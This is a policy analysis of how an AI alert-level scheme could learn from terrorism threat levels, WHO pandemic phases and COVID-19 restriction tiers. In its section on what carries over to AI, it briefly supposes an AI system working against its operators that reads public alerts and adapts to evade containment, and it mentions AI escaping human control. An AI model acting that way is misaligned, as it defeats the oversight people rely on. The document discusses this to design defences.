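Investigators may not know for weeks whether AI contributed to an incident. Under California's law, a model must "materially contribute" to the harm. The EU AI Act also covers indirect causes. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, a company can report an incident when a link to its model is reasonably likely or, if somebody has died, merely suspected. Truby's lower standard for an international emergency is close to the code's rule for deaths, because it requires only that AI be a credible suspected cause.

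Gomez and colleagues would keep a doubtful incident under assessment while investigators look for better evidence. They recognise that an alarm over an incident that turns out to be unrelated to AI makes people trust the system less, while a delay may let the harm spread.

The alleged ricin plot shows how hard the rule is to follow. In November 2025 the Indian authorities disrupted what they believed was a planned poison attack. The suspect was a qualified doctor who already knew some toxicology, and there was no public evidence that he had used an AI model. Gomez and colleagues discarded the case, even though AI's role was unknown rather than disproved and their own rule calls for keeping such a case open. If investigators had found that a model gave him expert-level help, the case would have escalated immediately. Gomez and colleagues wonder whether the framework needs a "hold for investigation"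 status.

At level 2 of an alert scale, officials would meet and ask the relevant developers to preserve and check their records, which would do little harm if the suspicion behind the alert proved wrong. They would need stronger evidence before asking anyone to suspend a model. The police and the developer may each hold only part of that evidence, so the scheme should specify in advance how they can share it.

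The severity of an incident is often just as uncertain at first. Gomez and colleagues want officials to start from the worst case that is consistent with the first reports, then revise it as they learn more. They borrow the argument from environmental economics that when damage may be permanent and its extent is unknown, it is valuable to keep options open until better information arrives. Starting from the worst case works well for meetings and requests for information, but it could justify almost any suspension. An order to suspend a widely used model should also depend on how likely the worst case is.

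### When to lower the level

Officials who start from the worst case will often need to lower the level later, and they need evidence for that too. Gomez and colleagues divide recovery into four stages, which could serve as tests for a stand-down:

- **Containment:** has the harmful process stopped? Officials can usually judge this within hours.
- **Control:** can the people responsible direct, change and shut down the system again? This takes days or weeks to assess.
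- **Technical recovery:** can engineers restore the model and its data? This takes weeks or months, especially if they have to retrain the model.
- **Social recovery:** have public trust, markets and institutions recovered? Nobody may know for years.

Officials could reasonably leave the highest level once they have confirmed containment and control, and handle technical repairs at a lower level. They shouldn't wait for public trust to recover, because an emergency might then last for years.

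A short quiet period is weak evidence that the danger has passed. Suppose a type of attack happens at random, on average once every three months. Even if the danger hasn't changed, the chance of a month without an attack is about 72%. Officials who thought there was a 50% chance that the danger had passed should raise their estimate only to about 58% after one quiet month. If only half of all attacks are detected, they should raise it to just 54%. Even with perfect detection, their estimate would reach 88% only after six quiet months.

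Incidents can also stop because of the government's response. Nobody can misuse a model through a service that is switched off, so a month without incidents during a suspension is little evidence of what will happen when the service returns. It is safer to restore access in stages and watch for problems at each one.

When incidents stop, attackers may also just be waiting. In the Russian campaign, the gaps between incidents were long enough that the framework's time limits of 30 to 90 days could have kept them from being linked. Gomez and colleagues note that the framework has no way to reopen an expired period when new evidence connects older events. A stand-down rule should allow for this.

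Better evidence comes from checking the specific danger that raised the level. After a near miss, officials can check that the developer has fixed the fault and that other developers have looked for it in their own systems. After an alert about intent, they can look for arrests, a loss of access to the model, or signs that the original intelligence was wrong. For a continuing harm, the rate of harm should return to its agreed range and stay there. Anthropic's test results for the new filter on Fable 5 were the right kind of evidence, though an independent tester should confirm such results before officials rely on them.

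The level is hardest to lower after model weights are stolen, because nobody can prove that every copy is gone. Officials could still lower it once operators of critical services had fixed the weaknesses the model was likely to exploit, or once equally capable models were so widely available that the stolen copy added little danger. In the second case, the emergency would be over, but the everyday risk would be higher than before the theft.

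## What do terrorism threat levels show?

Terrorism threat levels are the closest precedent for a public AI alert level, because officials use both to warn of harm that may be about to happen. The United States had a colour-coded scale from 2002 to 2011, and auditors and scholars documented how it failed. Britain's scale has lasted longer, perhaps because British officials decide separately how serious the threat is and what to do about it.

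### The American colour code

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials issued a series of warnings so general that the public complained. President George W. Bush responded in March 2002 with the Homeland Security Advisory System. *Homeland Security Presidential Directive-3* (Bush, 2002) set out five levels of risk and suggested measures for federal agencies to consider at each one.

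| Level | Risk of attack | Examples of suggested measures |
|---|---|---|
| Green (low) | Low | Train staff, rehearse plans, check buildings for weaknesses |
| Blue (guarded) | General | Test communications with command posts, update emergency procedures |
| Yellow (elevated) | Significant | Watch critical places more closely, coordinate plans with neighbouring areas |
| Orange (high) | High | Work with police and the National Guard, move or cancel public events, admit only essential staff to threatened sites |
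| Red (severe) | Severe | Mobilise specialist teams, restrict transport, close public and government buildings |

Each level also includes the measures below it. The Lifeboat Foundation's scale follows this directive closely.

The attorney general set the level at first, and the secretary of homeland security took over in 2003. Federal agencies had to respond when the level changed, but each wrote its own measures. The system was voluntary for states, cities and companies.

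The levels were hard to tell apart. Orange meant a "high" risk and red a "severe" one, and "risk" covered both the probability of an attack and the damage it could do. The American Psychological Association pointed out that people interpret such words differently, and suggested rating probability and severity separately. *Color Bind* (2007), by the political scientists Shapiro and Cohen, notes that a government plan from January 2001 had described the intelligence that would trigger each level. Bush's directive has no such descriptions.

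The actions tied to each level were just as vague. According to Shapiro and Cohen, the designers gave agencies and local officials twelve months to write down what they would do at each colour, so that the White House could choose a level knowing what response it would produce. But the agencies and officials had more pressing work and never wrote the protocols. In large national exercises in 2003 and 2005, participants still didn't know what particular agencies should do at red.

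### Nine years at yellow or above

Officials never lowered the national threat level below yellow. By 2009, yellow had effectively become the default, as FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report* pointed out.

US officials had raised the terrorism threat level to orange eight times by mid-2007. Shapiro and Cohen found that none of these alerts ended because police had broken up a terrorist cell. Only one, for financial firms in August 2004, was publicly linked to later arrests, and there was no evidence that the alert had led to them. The alerts may still have done some good, since extra guards can deter an attacker without anyone finding out, but the public had almost no evidence that they worked.

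Officials used red once, in August 2006, and only for flights from Britain to the United States, after the discovery of a plot to blow up airliners on that route. Passengers noticed the new rules on hand luggage, which aviation security officials ordered directly, and the press paid little attention to the colour.

Officials then lowered the aviation level to orange, the Associated Press (2009) reports. It was still orange more than four years after the plot, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2010). An earlier version of the page, *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2009), advises people to prepare an emergency kit, make a family plan and report anything suspicious. This advice is sensible on any day, so people could not tell from the colour what to do differently.

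The tight coupling between the top level and its measures also distorted assessments lower on the scale. In February 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq, the administration lowered the level from orange to yellow so that it could raise it again when the war began. An anonymous official said the administration wanted to avoid red, which would have meant closing public facilities and could have caused panic.

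Later that year the department promised to raise the level only on credible, detailed evidence of an imminent attack. It broke this promise in July 2005, when it raised the level for public transport to orange after the London bombings despite having no specific, credible information about an attack in America. A month later, it lowered the level because it had no specific information.

### What the orange alerts cost

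*Homeland Security* (2004), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO, is based on survey replies from 26 federal agencies and 43 states and territories about three orange alerts between March 2003 and January 2004.

Sixteen of the agencies reported extra spending during at least one alert. Their average daily costs ranged from about $190 to $3.7 million. Nearly all the agencies that reported costs for both of the first two alerts spent less than 1% of their annual homeland security funding on the two combined. Most agencies spent less per day on the third alert than on the first, in some cases because they had strengthened their everyday security in the meantime. Other agencies spent nothing extra because they moved guards from other duties, and the accounts don't show the work those guards would otherwise have done.

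No one produced a reliable national total for what the alerts cost. A director at a Washington think tank estimated $1 billion a week by taking the money Congress had provided for a broader wartime security operation and dividing it by the number of weeks the operation lasted. The US Conference of Mayors estimated that cities were spending $69.5 million a week, but only 145 of its 1,185 members had replied, and the conference hadn't told them what to count. One state estimated that a single alert had cost it $3.7 million but could verify only about $1.3 million.

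Before its first alert, a government starting an AI scale should decide how to record costs, including those to customers who lose access to a model. Otherwise it will struggle to learn which measures are worth repeating. The Department of Homeland Security also missed an easier chance to learn, as only eight of the 40 states that answered on this point said the department had asked how effective their measures were during the third alert.

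Poor communication added to the burden. Sixteen of 24 federal agencies and 15 of 40 states learned of at least one change in the level from the media before the department told them. In May 2003 the media reported a rise in the level before officials had decided on it. When the national level fell in January 2004, one federal agency kept its orange measures for another week because nobody had told it whether Washington was still on heightened alert.

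Even those who heard in time often didn't know what to protect. Thirty-two of 41 states told GAO that they didn't have enough information about the threat. The department asked some states to guard sites that had already closed. Agencies and states also complained of "code-orange alert fatigue" when they had to maintain the extra security for more than a few days.

### Why people stopped responding

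Police officers in Phoenix worked twelve-hour shifts during the first orange alert, in September 2002, but not during later ones. Utah raised its own level for the first alert but kept it at yellow for later ones because it had no specific information about a threat.

The public understood the colours but did little in response. In polls that Shapiro and Cohen cite, 73% of people could name the current level and 57% thought the system gave useful information, but only 9% had changed their daily routine. By August 2004, about 40% suspected that rises in the level were at least partly political. President Bush's approval rating rose by an average of about 3% after the level went up. This shows that his administration could gain from an alert, but not that it raised the level for that reason. Tom Ridge, the first secretary of homeland security, later said that other officials had sometimes pushed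 for a rise on evidence that his department found unconvincing.

Shapiro and Cohen explain the loss of trust with Bayes's rule, which shows how far new evidence should change a belief. If A is an attack and B is an alert, the rule is:

Pr(A | B) = Pr(B | A) × Pr(A) ÷ Pr(B)

Here Pr(A) is how likely an attack seemed before the alert, Pr(B | A) is how likely officials are to issue an alert before a real attack, and Pr(B) is how likely they are to issue one at all, including false alarms. The result, Pr(A | B), is how likely an attack should seem after the alert. A site manager then divides this by the number of possible targets.

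Suppose managers put the chance of an attack this month at 1% and believe that officials would issue an alert before 80% of attacks. If they expect a false alert in 5% of months without an attack, an alert should raise their estimate to about 14%. If they have learned from experience to expect false alerts in 20% of those months, the same alert should raise it to only about 4%. With 100 equally likely targets, each manager's own risk is 0.14% in the first case and 0.04% in the second, and few managers would pay for extra guards at either level of risk.

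If officials could narrow the alert to ten targets, even the distrustful manager would face a risk of about 0.4%. In this example, naming the targets does more than restoring trust. Shapiro and Cohen still prefer to build trust, because specific warnings can expose intelligence sources. They may also lead managers who are not on the list to relax while attackers look for an easier target. The group that bombed Bali in 2002 had first considered the US embassy in Jakarta, but found it too well protected.

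They propose that the federal government negotiate the measures for each level in advance with states and companies. They argue that people are more likely to comply with an authority when they believe it made its decisions fairly. This argument rests mainly on theory and psychological research, so it doesn't prove that negotiation would have saved the colour system. But the lack of protocols was clearly one of the system's main faults, and negotiation would at least have produced some.

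### The 2009 review and the end of the colours

In 2009 a 17-member task force that included Democrats and Republicans, mayors, governors and police executives reviewed the system. According to Security Debrief, which reproduces their main findings, the members were evenly divided on whether to keep the colours but agreed unanimously that the system needed substantial reform.

The task force observed that officials found it easier to raise the level than to lower it. It suggested a raised level should lapse after 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping it. It also wanted three levels instead of five, alerts for particular regions or industries, and advice the public could act on. After each alert, it wanted officials to explain what had happened to the threat. These explanations might have helped with the problem Shapiro and Cohen identified, since people who never learn why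 an alert ended may assume it was false.

The task force also credited the system with encouraging thousands of police forces, fire departments, companies and other organisations to plan for different levels. Shapiro and Cohen are harsher. They describe the system as completely marginalised among state and local governments and the public, though they think the colours helped officials develop a common language for warnings. Both judgements may be fair, because a police force can benefit from writing a plan and still decline to carry it out when officials issue the next alert without saying what the threat is.

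In 2011 the department replaced the colours with the National Terrorism Advisory System, which it designed to give the public "timely, detailed information", according to *Advisories*. Each alert gives the reason for the warning, what people can do and an expiry date, which officials can extend if the threat continues. The system has no permanent national level, so officials don't have to take the political risk of lowering one.

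The new system had the opposite problem of too few alerts. *The Problem of Warning*, a Stanford thesis, describes it as "silent since its inception". In December 2015 the department added bulletins, which were milder notices about general trends, but a year later *Back to Threat-Level Orange* (Wein, 2016) still argued that the system needed updating. Expiry dates prevent a permanent yellow level, but officials still need another way to share moderate concerns if the standard for an alert is so high that they never issue one.

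### The British split and the Manchester Arena attack

The Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC), which is part of MI5, sets Britain's threat level separately from the response levels at individual sites. Officials used to keep the threat levels from the public. They told GAO in 2004 that they wanted to protect intelligence sources, avoid tipping off terrorists, and spare people anxiety about dangers they could usually do nothing to reduce. The government began publishing the national level in August 2006.

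On 22 May 2017 a suicide bomber killed 22 people at Manchester Arena. The threat level had been severe, the second highest, since August 2014. The next day JTAC raised it to critical because investigators feared the bomber had accomplices who might attack again. Ministers approved the use of soldiers under an existing plan, Operation Temperer. Nearly a thousand troops took over guard duties at important sites, which freed armed police to patrol elsewhere. JTAC lowered the level to severe on 27 May, after police made several arrests, and the soldiers withdrew over the next few days.

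The rise to critical moved the response level from heightened to exceptional, which gave site managers a reason to tighten security. But the analysts did not send in the soldiers, and the new level did not require ministers to do so. The soldiers could still deploy quickly because officials had written the plan in advance. This gave Britain much of the speed of a predefined action without making the deployment automatic.

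The attack doesn't prove that the threat level was too low, since severe already meant that an attack was highly likely. It also doesn't prove that the analysts had judged the threat well, because the level stayed at severe for almost three years and nearly any attack in that period would have happened at severe. A proper test of the scale would compare how often attacks and serious plots occurred at each level, which is difficult because the level rarely changes.

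The arena's staff also couldn't learn from the level which night or building was at risk. A public inquiry later found that people responsible for security there had missed chances to identify the bomber as a threat. When the level stays at severe for years, people can start to treat it as routine, much as happened with yellow in the United States.

On 3 June, a week after the level came down, three attackers killed eight people at London Bridge. JTAC kept the level at severe. Analysts had raised the level over a particular fear about the Manchester bomber's associates and lowered it when that fear receded, so the attack should not be blamed on the reduction. Officials ending an AI alert would need to explain which danger had passed, or people might take the announcement as a promise that no other emergency would follow.

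### France's menu of measures

France's Vigipirate is more a security plan than a forecast. In 2007, according to Shapiro and Cohen, it had four coloured levels controlled by the prime minister's office. Each level required specific actions, such as replacing rubbish bins with plastic bags or adding checks at government buildings. France moved to the red level after the London bombings of July 2005 and sent more gendarmes to railway stations.

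France dropped its colour-coded levels in 2014, and a revision in December 2016 set three levels: vigilance, reinforced security with a risk of attack, and attack emergency. Some measures now apply all the time. Officials choose the rest from a prepared list to suit the threat, so the same level can mean extra protection for schools in one month and for Christmas markets in another. France reserves the highest level for the immediate aftermath of an attack or for when known terrorists are at large, and intends it to last only as long as the crisis.

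A menu of measures could suit the middle of an AI scale. At level 3 of the illustrative scale, for example, officials could choose whether to ask a developer to block one kind of request, limit access to vetted users or withdraw the model. The developer would know every option in advance and could rehearse it. But officials could pick the mildest measure and still claim to have followed the plan, so they should have to record why they chose it.

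### MI5's AI Threat Assessment Centre

Britain is now applying part of its terrorism model to AI. On 13 October 2026 MI5's director general, Ken McCallum, announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre, which MI5 had launched earlier in the year, according to CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons*. Rediff's *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (2026) reports that the centre will produce "all-source assessments", which means its analysts can combine secret intelligence with other evidence.

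The centre is MI5's third of this kind, after those for terrorism and threats from foreign states. It draws on experts from the AI Security Institute, the National Crime Agency and the National Cyber Security Centre. Its analysts are meant to distinguish real threats from exaggerated ones and help set priorities. McCallum also hopes it will prevent agencies from giving conflicting assessments. The government will decide how to respond, according to UA.News' *MI5 establishes AI threat assessment center in the UK*.

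The announcement did not include an AI threat level, as far as press accounts show. The centre may grade threats privately, as JTAC did before 2006. But the public and hospital managers currently have no AI equivalent of "substantial" or "severe" to consult, and there is no public list of what ministers would do in response to a serious assessment.

McCallum spoke mainly about people misusing AI. MI5 had caught terrorists trying to use it to improve their reconnaissance and attack methods. He put the most emphasis on its possible use in biological weapons, though he said this had not yet happened. He treated "the potential risks posed by AI itself" as a separate matter, according to LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*. A year earlier, he had said that MI5 also needed to think about autonomous systems that might escape human control, and that AI might never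 "mean" to cause harm, according to The Independent's *MI5 looking at potential risk from out-of-control AI* (2025).

### What carries over to AI

The main difficulty in copying a terrorism scale is that it summarises intelligence about human adversaries, while an AI scale would also have to cover accidents and systems that act on their own. Developers usually see the first signs of these problems, so an AI centre needs regular access to their test results and incident records as well as secret intelligence.

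A single level would also leave out the cause of the threat, which people need to know to respond well. Suppose a hospital learns that the AI threat level is severe. If criminals are using a model to break into networks, the hospital should patch its software and watch for intruders. If its own AI scheduling system has a dangerous fault, staff should switch to manual booking. An alert could state both the level and the cause, or officials could rate misuse, accidents and loss of control separately. Separate ratings would be clearer for specialists, though the public might find three levels harder to follow than one.

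The cause also affects how much officials should publish. A warning can help criminals, but a faulty scheduling system won't change its behavior in response to one, so officials can describe the fault openly unless an attacker could exploit it. An AI system working against its operators might be able to read a public alert and adapt to it, so responders should keep their containment plans off any computer the system could reach.

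Some of the remedies for the American system would be easier to apply to AI. The federal government had to persuade fifty states and thousands of local bodies to act, but only a small number of companies build frontier models. Officials could negotiate with each company, in a few months, what it would do at each alert level. They could also rehearse telephone calls so that no developer first heard of an alert from a journalist. They could make alerts specific by naming the model, the version and the dangerous use instead of a place. Expiry dates and a public explanation after each alert would work much as they do for terrorism. Reaching hospitals, banks and power companies would still be difficult because they far outnumber developers.

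JTAC's analysts also have years of attacks and foiled plots to learn from, while the AI centre has very little comparable history. If it adopted words such as "highly likely" straight away, nobody would yet know how often its warnings came true. It could first privately record the probability it gave to specific events, such as the theft of a frontier model's weights within three months, and check whether they happened. Ministers would then have some idea how reliable its assessments were before they tied a suspension to one.

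## What do pandemic phases show?

The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, based its influenza phases on how far a new virus has spread, which is easier to check than the hidden intentions that terrorism analysts have to judge. But when WHO declared its highest phase during the 2009 swine flu pandemic, many people took it as a measure of how deadly the virus was. Other pandemic scales were meant to measure severity, or tied each level to restrictions on daily life.

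### WHO's six influenza phases

WHO introduced its pandemic phases in 1999 and revised them in 2005 and 2009. The definitions below come from WHO's 2009 guidance, which covers viruses that pass from animals to people.

| Phase | What has happened | Main recommended actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No animal influenza virus is known to have infected people | Write, rehearse and update national plans |
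| 2 | An animal virus has infected people | As phase 1 |
| 3 | The virus has caused scattered cases or small clusters, but does not spread easily between people | As phase 1 |
| 4 | The virus is spreading between people well enough to sustain outbreaks in a community | Try to contain the outbreak quickly; other countries get ready |
| 5 | Community outbreaks have occurred in two countries in the same WHO region | Affected countries carry out their plans; others prepare for imminent spread |
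| 6 | Community outbreaks have also occurred in a country in another region | As phase 5 |

None of these definitions covers how ill people become. WHO planned to report severity separately, as mild, intermediate or severe, and advised caution about tying national measures directly to that global rating. The phases were also a poor guide to how likely a pandemic was. WHO described the chance of one as "uncertain" throughout phases 1 to 3, so a move from phase 1 to phase 3 did not mean that a pandemic had become more likely.

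The link between phases and measures was advisory. Each government decided which measures to take, and could add its own distinctions, such as whether the virus had reached a neighbouring country. WHO also kept two decisions outside the phases because they were too urgent to wait for a formal announcement. A country could try to contain an outbreak before anyone declared phase 4, and experts could start deciding whether to switch vaccine production to the new virus before the phase changed.

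### Swine flu reaches phase 6

A new H1N1 influenza virus appeared in Mexico and the United States in spring 2009. WHO published its revised guidance on 25 April, the same day its director-general, Margaret Chan, declared an international emergency. The phases were therefore first tested in a real emergency before most governments had read the new version.

WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011) describes in detail what followed. It was written by an independent committee under Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine. WHO declared phase 4 on 27 April. The main action for that phase was rapid containment, with quarantine and antiviral drugs around the first outbreaks, but the virus had already spread too widely for this to work. WHO declared phase 5 two days later, when laboratories had confirmed 148 cases in nine countries. Britain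 had already activated its own plan.

Six weeks later, on 11 June, Chan declared phase 6 and described the pandemic as moderate. By 9 June, 73 countries had reported 26,563 confirmed cases, many of them in travellers. The definition of phase 6 required community outbreaks, and WHO waited until there was undeniable evidence of them in more than one region.

Shortly before the declaration, Keiji Fukuda, a senior WHO official, told reporters that phase 6 would mean wider spread, not more serious illness. He acknowledged that people would expect a higher number to mean greater concern. WHO had made the distinction harder to explain because, until 4 May, its website had said that influenza pandemics cause "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". Staff then removed the phrase without explanation, and critics accused WHO of secretly changing its definition of a pandemic.

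Some governments had also signed vaccine contracts that took effect at phase 6, and critics alleged that WHO had rushed the declaration to enrich manufacturers. The accusation was hard to answer because WHO kept the names of its emergency advisers secret until the pandemic was over. It then disclosed that five of them, and an outside adviser to the group, had declared possible conflicts of interest. Fineberg's committee found no evidence of commercial influence and noted that WHO had delayed phase 6 rather than hurried it.

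An AI alert level could have hidden consequences in the same way if insurers or government purchasing departments wrote it into their contracts. Whoever sets the level should know which contracts depend on it and disclose their own financial interests before the first alert.

WHO declared the pandemic over on 10 August 2010. In early June its advisers had judged that the worst had probably passed in many places, but they wanted to see what happened during the southern hemisphere's winter. Some governments thought the declaration came too late. A scale based on spread offers little help in deciding when to stand down, because a pandemic influenza virus usually keeps circulating as a seasonal strain.

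### The case against the phases, and the case for them

Fineberg's committee found the phases "needlessly complex", with more stages than distinct responses. It also thought governments had been using them for three purposes: planning ahead, describing the state of the world, and triggering action. A single number was poorly suited to all three. The first countries to suffer outbreaks found WHO's declarations late, while countries that the virus reached months later found them premature, and some of these started emergency measures before they had a single case.

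Officials had also spent years planning for a different disease, H5N1 bird flu, which had killed about 60% of people with confirmed infections but rarely spread from person to person. H1N1 spread quickly, and most patients did not need hospital care. The committee therefore suggested more flexible plans and as few as three phases (baseline, alert and pandemic).

Another fault was that WHO had no usable severity rating. Its officials used "mild" and "moderate" without defining them, sometimes for one patient's illness and sometimes for the whole pandemic. WHO had considered a numerical index in 2008 but decided conditions differed too much between countries. The committee wanted descriptive terms with numerical definitions, several kinds of evidence, and a statement of how uncertain each estimate was.

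It was more sympathetic about the early alarm. Of 899 people hospitalized in Mexico with the new virus, 58 became critically ill, and 41% of those 58 died. Many were young. Governments had to order vaccines before anyone knew how typical these patients were.

The best defence of the phases is that they got governments to plan at all. According to WHO, 74% of countries had a pandemic plan when H1N1 appeared. Reviewers examined 119 national plans and found that 68% followed WHO's phases. Officials in several regions later reported that preparation had helped, and the committee concluded that the planning process had mattered as much as the plans.

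This is decent evidence that the phases shaped what governments wrote in their plans, but weaker evidence that they improved the response. Only 8% of countries had rehearsed their plans, and about half had chosen national triggers for activating them. WHO's training and fear of bird flu might have produced useful plans without the six phases. The pandemic was also too mild to test the plans hard, and officials in several regions doubted they would have coped with a worse one.

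One action did work because WHO had prepared for it. Straight after declaring phase 5, WHO began sending three million courses of antiviral drugs to Mexico and 71 poorer countries, and it finished within a month. It had already stockpiled the drugs and chosen the countries. By contrast, no vaccine existed yet, and the first doses took about five months. For AI, the equivalent of the drug stockpile might be tested instructions for switching hospital systems to manual control, since these can't be written and tested overnight once a high alert is declared.

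### The 2013 guidance separates phases from national action

In June 2013, WHO replaced its six pandemic phases with four: interpandemic, alert, pandemic and a transition back to normal (Medical Xpress, 2013). The new phases took account of how much disease the virus caused as well as its spread.

The larger change was to separate the global phases from national measures. In its published answers to questions about the guidance, WHO (2013) calls the global phase an "average" of the situation in all countries. During an alert phase, one government might be fighting a large outbreak while another is still reviewing its plans, so each government should choose its measures by assessing its own risk. WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Risk Management Guidance* (2017), a later edition, keeps this separation and describes the earlier guidance as "overly rigid".

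The separation wasn't complete, since WHO acknowledged that declaring a pandemic could still bring legal or commercial agreements into effect. The separation also left more work to governments that were badly equipped for it. Fineberg's committee had found that as few as 10% of the countries answering a WHO survey had fully built the surveillance and response systems that international rules required. A health ministry with few laboratories and no modelling team may find a simple instruction more useful than advice to assess its own risk.

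An international AI alert level would have the same problem. Few governments can test a frontier model themselves, so many would probably copy a larger country's measures regardless of the official guidance.

### The US Pandemic Severity Index

The United States had already tried grading pandemics by how deadly they were. In February 2007 the Department of Health and Human Services published the Pandemic Severity Index, which had five categories modelled on those for hurricanes. CIDRAP's *HHS ties pandemic mitigation advice to severity* quotes Julie Gerberding, then director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), as saying that Americans already had different levels of severity in mind after Hurricane Katrina.

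The category depended mainly on the case fatality ratio, the share of sick people who die. To estimate deaths, the planners assumed that 30% of Americans would become ill, or 90 million people in a population of 300 million. The pandemic would then kill 90,000 people if the ratio were 0.1% and 1.8 million if it were 2%.

| Category | Share of patients who die | US deaths if 30% fall ill | School closure |
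|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.1% | Under 90,000 | Generally not recommended |
| 2 | 0.1% to under 0.5% | 90,000 to 450,000 | Consider for up to 4 weeks |
| 3 | 0.5% to under 1% | 450,000 to 900,000 | Consider for up to 4 weeks |
| 4 | 1% to under 2% | 900,000 to 1.8 million | Recommended for up to 12 weeks |
| 5 | 2% or more | 1.8 million or more | Recommended for up to 12 weeks |

In category 1, the only community measure was for sick people to stay at home, with antiviral drugs where available. Closing schools, changing work schedules and cancelling meetings were reserved for moderate and severe pandemics. This was sensible, because closing schools keeps parents from work and children from lessons. But the five categories led to only three different recommendations about schools, as did WHO's six phases.

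The harder problem was choosing the category in time. In May 2009 Christophe Fraser and colleagues published an early analysis of the Mexican outbreak in *Science*. They estimated that 0.4% of infected people had died, with a range of 0.3% to 1.8%. The central figure falls in category 2, but the range extends into category 4. A school superintendent could have used these estimates to justify either a few weeks of optional closure or a recommended closure of up to three months.

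Most of the uncertainty about the fatality ratio came from not knowing how many people had caught the virus. Fraser and colleagues estimated that about 23,000 people had been infected by late April, but the number could have been between 6,000 and 32,000. Their central estimate implies about 90 deaths, which would give a fatality ratio of 0.3% if 32,000 people had been infected and 1.5% if 6,000 had.

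Later figures varied even more, because researchers in different countries counted different groups of patients.

| Place | Who counted as a case | Share who died | Category on the US index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina, July 2009 | Reported cases | 2.2%, rising to 5.9% | 5 |
| Mexico | Confirmed cases in one health system | 2% | 5 |
| Worldwide, to March 2010 | Cases in WHO data | 1.28% | 4 |
| Greece | Laboratory-confirmed cases | 0.82% | 3 |
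| Mexico, early estimate | Estimated infections | 0.4% (0.3% to 1.8%) | 2 (2 to 4) |
| United States, later estimate | Estimated cases, including untested people | 0.02% | 1 |

The same virus thus fell into every category. The Mexican 2% comes from *Impact of antiviral treatment and hospital admission delay on risk of death*, which attributes the high figure partly to a surveillance system that found severe cases more easily than mild ones. *Outbreak of pandemic influenza A/H1N1 2009 in Nepal* cites the worldwide figure. *Fatal cases associated with pandemic influenza A (H1N1) reported in Greece* cautions that the Greek percentage is too high for a similar reason and reports no overall excess deaths in Greece up to the end of May 2010.

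CDC researchers later estimated that the pandemic caused about 12,500 deaths among 61 million cases in the US. This estimate is the most useful for grading the pandemic because it tries to include people who were ill but never tested. The fatality ratio is about a fifth of the threshold for category 2, which makes the pandemic category 1.

Officials cannot always discount early figures. According to *An Analysis of 332 Fatalities Infected with Pandemic 2009 Influenza A (H1N1)*, Argentine officials first treated the country's high death rate as an artefact of surveillance, but remained worried that the disease was taking a different course there. Early death rates can also be too low, because deaths occur some time after infection.

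As with the first cases in a pandemic, the first AI incidents that officials hear of will probably be the worst ones, and some of the harm from them will not have appeared yet. An early severity rating could therefore be too high or too low. It should come with a range, and officials should check whether their planned action would make sense at both ends.

In 2009, American officials acted before they had a precise fatality figure. On 1 May the CDC advised schools with a confirmed case to consider closing for up to 14 days. On 5 May, with more evidence that most illness was mild, it stopped recommending closure. The change was awkward for families, but the early caution did little harm because officials reversed the advice within days.

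CDC later replaced the index with the Pandemic Severity Assessment Framework, which rates how easily a virus spreads separately from how ill it makes people. CDC's *Community Mitigation Guidelines to Prevent Pandemic Influenza* (2017) sets out a seven-step clinical scale with three measures: deaths among cases, hospital admissions among cases, and deaths among hospital patients.

The third measure helps because hospitals can count their patients even when nobody knows how many people are ill at home. In the Mexican health system, 14% of hospital patients with confirmed H1N1 died, which is step 5 of seven. Fraser's 0.4% is also step 5. The 2% figure for all confirmed cases would be step 7, and an analyst could tell from the mismatch that the mild cases were missing. Ratings on the new scale are still far from certain, since Fraser's full range runs from step 5 to step 7. American hospitals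 also had a much lower death rate, which would put the United States on step 2.

### New Zealand's four levels

During COVID-19 some governments used levels to impose restrictions directly. New Zealand announced its system on 21 March 2020, with four levels called prepare, reduce, restrict and lockdown. The country started at level 2 and moved to level 4 on 25 March. At level 4 people had to stay at home except for essential work, food, medical care and local exercise. Most businesses and all schools closed.

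These were response levels, although the government called them alert levels. Each level had a published list of rules, so when the government moved to level 4, a restaurant owner could look up exactly what had to happen by midnight. The cabinet chose the level on advice from health officials. Because the rules were closely tied to the level, the political argument was about which level to choose.

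The government soon had to make an exception to the four levels. After a new outbreak in August 2020, Auckland spent two and a half weeks at level 3. Ministers wanted to reopen the city but thought ordinary level 2 was too loose, so on 31 August they moved it to what became known as level 2.5. Most gatherings there were limited to 10 people, compared with 100 at level 2 elsewhere. In October 2021 the government also split Auckland's level 3 into steps.

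The half-step let ministers relax the rules gradually instead of leaving the city at level 3, but it made the short scale harder to remember. The levels had been part of a policy of eliminating the virus, which the Delta variant made impractical. In December 2021, New Zealand replaced them with a red, orange and green system that relied more on vaccination, and it dropped that system in September 2022.

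The High Court ruled in August 2020 that for the first nine days of level 4 the government had told people to stay at home without a valid legal order, though the judges thought the measure itself was justified. People had stayed at home in large numbers anyway, which suggests that a clear official instruction can work before anyone tests its legal basis. However, most of them presumably believed the instruction was compulsory, and a large company with its own lawyers would be more likely to check.

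### England's tiers

On 14 October 2020, England introduced three tiers, called medium, high and very high, and placed each area in one of them. In tier 1, people could meet indoors in groups of up to six. In tier 2, households could not mix indoors. In tier 3, they also could not mix in most outdoor venues, and pubs had to close unless they served proper meals.

Raising the tier could take a long time because local leaders knew what it would cost. Greater Manchester's mayor, Andy Burnham, argued with ministers for days over financial support before they imposed tier 3 on the region in October. He had a reasonable case that businesses needed more help, but infections were spreading while he and ministers negotiated. Agreeing on compensation before the first outbreak would have removed one reason for delay. A company that must suspend its AI product would probably bargain in the same way.

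A national lockdown interrupted the tiers in November. They returned on 2 December with stricter rules, and pubs in tier 3 could offer only takeaway or delivery. The tier 3 label therefore meant different restrictions in December than in October.

Later that month scientists found that a new variant, now called Alpha, was spreading much faster. Ministers announced a fourth tier on 19 December and applied it the next day to London and much of south-east England. Residents had to stay at home and non-essential shops had to close. Officials could write the new tier quickly because it closely resembled the November lockdown. By the end of December most of England was in tier 4, and a new national lockdown replaced the tiers in the first week of January.

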